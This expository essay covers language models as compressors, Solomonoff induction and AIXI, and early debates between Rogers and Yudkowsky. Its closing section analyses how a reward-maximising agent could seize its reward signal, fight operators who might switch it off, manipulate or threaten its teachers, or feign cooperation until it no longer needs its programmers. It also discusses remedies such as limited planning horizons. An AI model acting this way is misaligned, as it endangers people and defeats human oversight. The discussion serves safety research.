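A language model is a neural network trained to give probabilities for the next piece of a text. Because prediction and compression are linked, this training also teaches the network to compress text. Most language models use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for machine translation.

In a 2024 paper, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, and arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. The standard program gzip compressed the same text to 32.3%. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed patches of images to 43.4%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

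Kolmogorov complexity, however, includes the size of the decompressor. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and compressed text together are 140 times the size of the original text. A much smaller Transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed the text to 17.7% of its original size, including the parameters. The sender and receiver can also avoid transmitting parameters by starting with the same untrained network and training it on the text as they go. Then only the training program adds to the compressed size.

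Delétang's result shows that the models compress well, which is a weaker claim than that they approximate Solomonoff induction. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues tested this more directly. They ran random programs on a simple universal computer and trained several kinds of neural network to predict the outputs. Minimizing prediction error on such data pushes a network towards the predictions of the universal prior, restricted to programs that run within the time allowed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that Transformers beat all the other networks. They did worse on sequences of lengths they had not seen in training, which later work attributes to how they represented each symbol's position.

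Sterkenburg's objection that loose claims of approximation are empty does not apply to this experiment, because the team chose the universal computer before training the networks. The team still cannot measure exactly how close the networks came to the ideal, since nobody can compute the ideal's predictions.

Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock went further in 2024, proposing that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method. Wan and Mei offer support in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), which found that language models improve more from extra training on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. Solomonoff induction shifts its weights most after a bad prediction, but so does nearly any method that learns from its errors, so the finding is only weak evidence that language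 models approximate Solomonoff induction.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that self-improving AI will need to synthesize symbolic models. For example, a purely statistical compressor needs as much space for the digits of π as for random digits, because all ten digits are equally common, while Solomonoff induction finds the short program that generates them. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds no general mathematical equivalence between Transformers and Solomonoff induction, because a Transformer combines a finite set of learned transformations while Solomonoff induction averages over programs. But it looks for assumptions under which a Transformer could carry out a tractable form of the same principle.

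The theory has also helped to explain why very large networks work on new data. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson applied an older type of bound to this question. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model h trained on n independent examples has an error rate on new examples of at most

training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The length of any compressed file that reproduces the model can replace K(h), giving a looser but still valid limit on error without the need to compute K(h). If a network trained on ten million examples compresses to 100,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new examples is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. If it compresses to a million bits, the limit is 18.6 points. A network with a huge number of parameters can therefore still generalize if it compresses well.

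Rogers was right that better prediction and compression could take AI a long way towards generality, since today's most capable systems are built on training to predict the next token. He was wrong to expect so little from mainstream AI, which produced the Transformer without deriving it from Solomonoff's formula. The 2002 estimate about silicon also looks better now than it did then. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction loss is roughly proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much computation, but this growth is far slower than the exponential growth of a search through 2^l programs.

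## Does the theory fit an AI that is part of the world and must be safe?

Yudkowsky replied to Rogers's extropy-chat message about five hours later, on 22 November 2004. He criticized the model of an agent that comes with universal induction, starting with how the agent makes decisions, but he did not dispute that universal induction predicts well.

AIXI ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky called this a special case of decision-making that does not describe humans. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences obey a few consistency rules. People often break these rules. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance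 of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the value of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the value of $5 million, and the second choice implies the reverse.

This mattered to Yudkowsky because of Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed so that its goals remain good for humanity. Under Collective Volition, his proposal at the time, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. An AI that looked for a utility function behind every human choice would misread people who don't have one. A month earlier on SL4, Wei Dai had warned that an AI could not repair a carelessly defined utility function, a problem he described as inherited from AIXI. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the whole problem of Friendly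 AI, but added that Collective Volition should not assume a utility function.

The argument counts against Rogers's claim that every intelligent system derives from the full model, because humans are intelligent and do not follow the model's decision rule, except perhaps as a rough approximation. It does not affect induction, since a Solomonoff predictor can learn to predict inconsistent choices as long as some computable process produces them.

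### One algorithm or many?

Rogers and Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 about whether one algorithm could account for intelligence. The dispute began when Spike Jones, a member of the Extropians list, wondered whether existing computers could support a rapid takeoff by a seed AI, meaning an AI that improves its own design. Yudkowsky answered that the Internet already had enough computing power. Rogers (2001) disagreed in *AI over the Internet* on 27 May, arguing that slow links between computers would cripple every plausible AI architecture.

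Yudkowsky thought a seed AI could adapt its thinking to the network by sending out independent packages of work and collecting the results later. Rogers proposed calculating the maximum throughput by treating the AI as an algorithm and the Internet as a single piece of hardware. He expected that a job that took a "basement cluster" a day might take years over the Internet. He later cited Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding machines. If a twentieth of the work has to run in sequence, the whole job can run at most twenty times faster, however many machines are added.

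On 28 May Yudkowsky answered, "A real AI is a system." He thought Rogers was imagining something like a huge search tree or neural network. He argued that a system has many components, each built from algorithms, and that a seed AI could rewrite any component that ran badly on the Internet, unless the thought required fast communication. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) developed this into a theory of intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another.

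On 2 June Rogers replied that "a specific organization of algorithms is itself an algorithm". He expected the core of an AI to be elegant and to need fewer than 50,000 lines of code, although the structures it created would be vast. He saw "duct-taping" extra modules onto an AI as a sign of broken theory. He wrote that the brain does everything by organising simple units, neurons.

Rogers was right by definition, but that proves little, because a payroll program and a chess program also make up one algorithm if they run on the same computer. His throughput calculation required an algorithm for general AI, which nobody had. His prediction of a small core was bolder and has held up better. A programmer can write a Transformer in a few hundred lines, and training then sets the values of its billions of parameters.

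None of this shows that the small core must be universal induction. An AI with many components could still fall under a common theory, since every component that predicts something could be compared with Solomonoff's ideal. Engineers could use that ideal as a standard for those components, but they would still need another theory to decide which components to build and how to connect them.

### Can AIXI learn what a hammer would do to it?

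In his 2004 reply, Yudkowsky also objected that classical induction and decision theory treat an AI as "hermetically sealed" except for one input channel and one output channel. AIXI cannot model what hitting itself over the head with a hammer would do to its thinking, because the programs q in Hutter's formula represent only the environment. AIXI's reasoning takes place outside them, in the max operations, which describe AIXI as choosing well in every later cycle whatever happens inside q.

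An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and that world can change or destroy it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his world, like someone playing a video game, and AIXI is a good model of him. Emmy is made of the same pieces as her surroundings, so she has to think about herself, including dangers that arise within her own reasoning.

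In 2014 Rob Bensinger took up a version of the argument that Yudkowsky called the anvil problem. Bensinger imagined an AIXI that is rewarded for scientific discovery and drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It has always received another observation after each action, so it expects one after the anvil too. Suppose one program predicts that observations continue, and another is identical except for an instruction to halt when the anvil hits. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. Both programs fit everything AIXI has seen, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until the anvil lands.

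One of several AIXI specialists who replied anonymously saw no real difference between death and an endless black screen with the lowest possible reward, which AIXI can certainly represent. AIXI's hypotheses can also include damage. If one action starts to have the effect of another after cycle 718, that is a different computable environment. A blow that paralyses AIXI's robot body can appear as an environment that ignores the agent's actions from then on. The max operations still select the best future actions, but those actions no longer affect anything. AIXI would still predict the lost reward correctly, though it would be mistaken about what had broken. The specialist added that any learner, including a human, may do something harmful before it has learned better.

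This is a good answer for damage that AIXI can survive or observe. If AIXI has watched anvils destroy other robots, a program with one law for all robots may well be shorter than one with an exception for AIXI's own robot. It is less clear how confident AIXI can become about a fatal event it has never experienced. Another specialist thought the probability AIXI gives to its own death could approach 1 after suitable experience, but wanted a formal proof or disproof. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* adds that a computable approximation such as AIXItl would be a physical object, so things could affect it without passing through its input channel. For example, heat could corrupt its memory without first producing an observation.

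In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter examined the idea of death mathematically. Some programs in Hutter's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and his colleagues interpreted the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it would receive zero reward. Ten more cycles with a reward of 0.5 each are worth 5, which is better than death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the same ten cycles are worth −5 and death is the better choice. Whether a real AIXI "would commit suicide", as Yudkowsky had written, therefore depends partly on where its designer sets the zero on the reward scale.

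### Worlds that contain the agent

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction and AIXI apply only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. Those hypotheses cover environments whose probabilities a computer can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if an AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not one of its hypotheses. This objection applies to the induction in Rogers's foundation, and faster computers would not solve the problem.

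Yudkowsky had made a related argument about AIXItl on the AGI list in early 2003. He said that a human could pass a certain fair, physically possible challenge and AIXItl could not. Shane Legg guessed that it involved statements like those in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Yudkowsky said it did not, because he expected AIXItl to judge those far better than people do. His challenge relied on cooperation between an agent and its copy, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Exact copies in identical situations make the same move, so they can only get 3 each or 1 each. AIXItl's copy is too large for it to simulate. If AIXItl treats the copy's move as a fixed part of the environment, defecting looks better whatever that move is, and both end up with 1. Repeated play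 might help, because "the other player copies my move" is a short program.

*Failures of an embodied AIXI* adds games in which an opponent can detect the waste heat from the agent's computation. AIXItl runs the same enormous search whichever action it takes, so it cannot choose to produce less heat. In the discussion, the post's author summed up the complaint as "AGI is not reduced to building better and better approximations of AIXI". A critic agreed, and objected only to the claim that Solomonoff's method of updating could never learn such facts. Both rejected a position very close to Rogers's, which reduces general AI to tractable induction.

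Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct repair, which people had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts (observations and rewards). Wyeth and Hutter's variant, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together, so the agent predicts its own behaviour along with the rest of the world.

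They proved that this predictor can fail in a simple environment where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it gives the correct percept is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount were 0.1, then after a hundred such shortfalls the probability of the correct history would be at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and it would keep falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor does not have this problem, because the probability it gives the correct history never falls below the weight of a short copying program.

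Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if the predictor rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. So in the copying environment, almost all the missing probability had gone to the possibility that the history would end, rather than to the wrong percept.

Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The negative result relies on an adversary picking a harmful, incomputable sequence of actions, but joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. It is also unknown whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

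Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, described in 2015. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such machines will output. The oracle may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its environments, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which gives reflective AIXI a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original. Its serious weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, and it is unclear how it would treat an AI that improves itself. So the tradition Rogers favoured can answer the embedded-agent objection, but the answer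 requires a larger class of hypotheses than the theory he recommended in 2004.

### The reward channel

Yudkowsky's remaining objection was about safety. He thought a reward channel "riveted to the input channel" was broken for Friendly AI, and that if AIXI did not kill itself "it would kill you". AIXI's reward is a number in its input, and its designers can only hope that the number stays tied to the task they intend. As long as they control the signal, the actions that finish the task are also the ones that make the number high. Once AIXI can take over the signal, it will pursue a high number whether or not that finishes the task.

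Suppose that AIXI earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle through honest work and would earn 1 per cycle by controlling the reward signal. Trying to seize the signal takes 1,000 cycles without reward, and if the attempt fails, AIXI never receives reward again. Over a million cycles, honest work earns 500,000 and a successful attempt earns 999,000, so AIXI makes the attempt if its chance of success is above about 50%. People who might switch it off or take back control would then be obstacles. Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI "would" kill its makers assumes that it has the opportunity and expects to succeed.

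Others on SL4 looked for safety in better rewards. In December 2002 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that the key to human safety was to control the values that reinforce a machine's learning. In June 2006 he was still debating whether reinforcement learning could produce intelligence without friendliness. In his AGI-list messages of 2003, Yudkowsky warned Goertzel that such a failure could go unnoticed. A purely selfish AI would learn to cooperate while its programmers could punish it, and they would take this as proof that their theory of morality worked. They would discover the mistake only when the AI no longer needed them. Yudkowsky valued AIXI as an "acid test" for such theories because its exact definition leaves no room for vague promises about future features. The later wiki article *AIXI*, by Yudkowsky and Muhia, compares the model to the perfect rolling sphere of physics,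 which is unrealistic but which students need to understand first.

Hutter took the danger seriously but was less certain about the outcome. He wrote in his 2005 book that an intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers, and that AIXI might hack its own reward. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so because of the long-term harm to its survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button. Hutter denied saying so and called these "mainly open questions".

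The comparison with drugs is weak. People avoid addiction partly because it would damage other things they care about, but AIXI's only goal is to maximize reward. It would have reason to avoid the hack only if the hack lowered its total reward, for instance by leaving it unable to protect itself. *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games* cites a 2011 result by Daniel Dewey that AIXI-like agents will generally find and modify the parts of their environment that produce their rewards.

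One remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. In the example above, an agent that counted only the next 1,500 cycles would earn 750 by working and at most 500 by seizing the signal. Hutter and two colleagues used this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their agent works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward. The design depends on the room staying sealed and on the agent learning that outside events cannot affect its current reward.

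Hibbard proposed a different remedy in 2012. He showed that an agent can avoid taking over its own reward if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and its utility function is defined on its internal model of the world instead of on a reward signal.

The reward objection does not weaken Rogers's case for induction as a way to predict, but it implies that better induction makes an agent like AIXI more dangerous, since a better predictor is also better at finding ways to take over the reward signal. Hibbard's remedy would also be hard to combine with Solomonoff's method, because the programs in Solomonoff's mixture need to agree only on the observations so far. One may represent the world as atoms and another in a form no human would recognise, and nothing in the universal prior identifies which parts of each program represent people.
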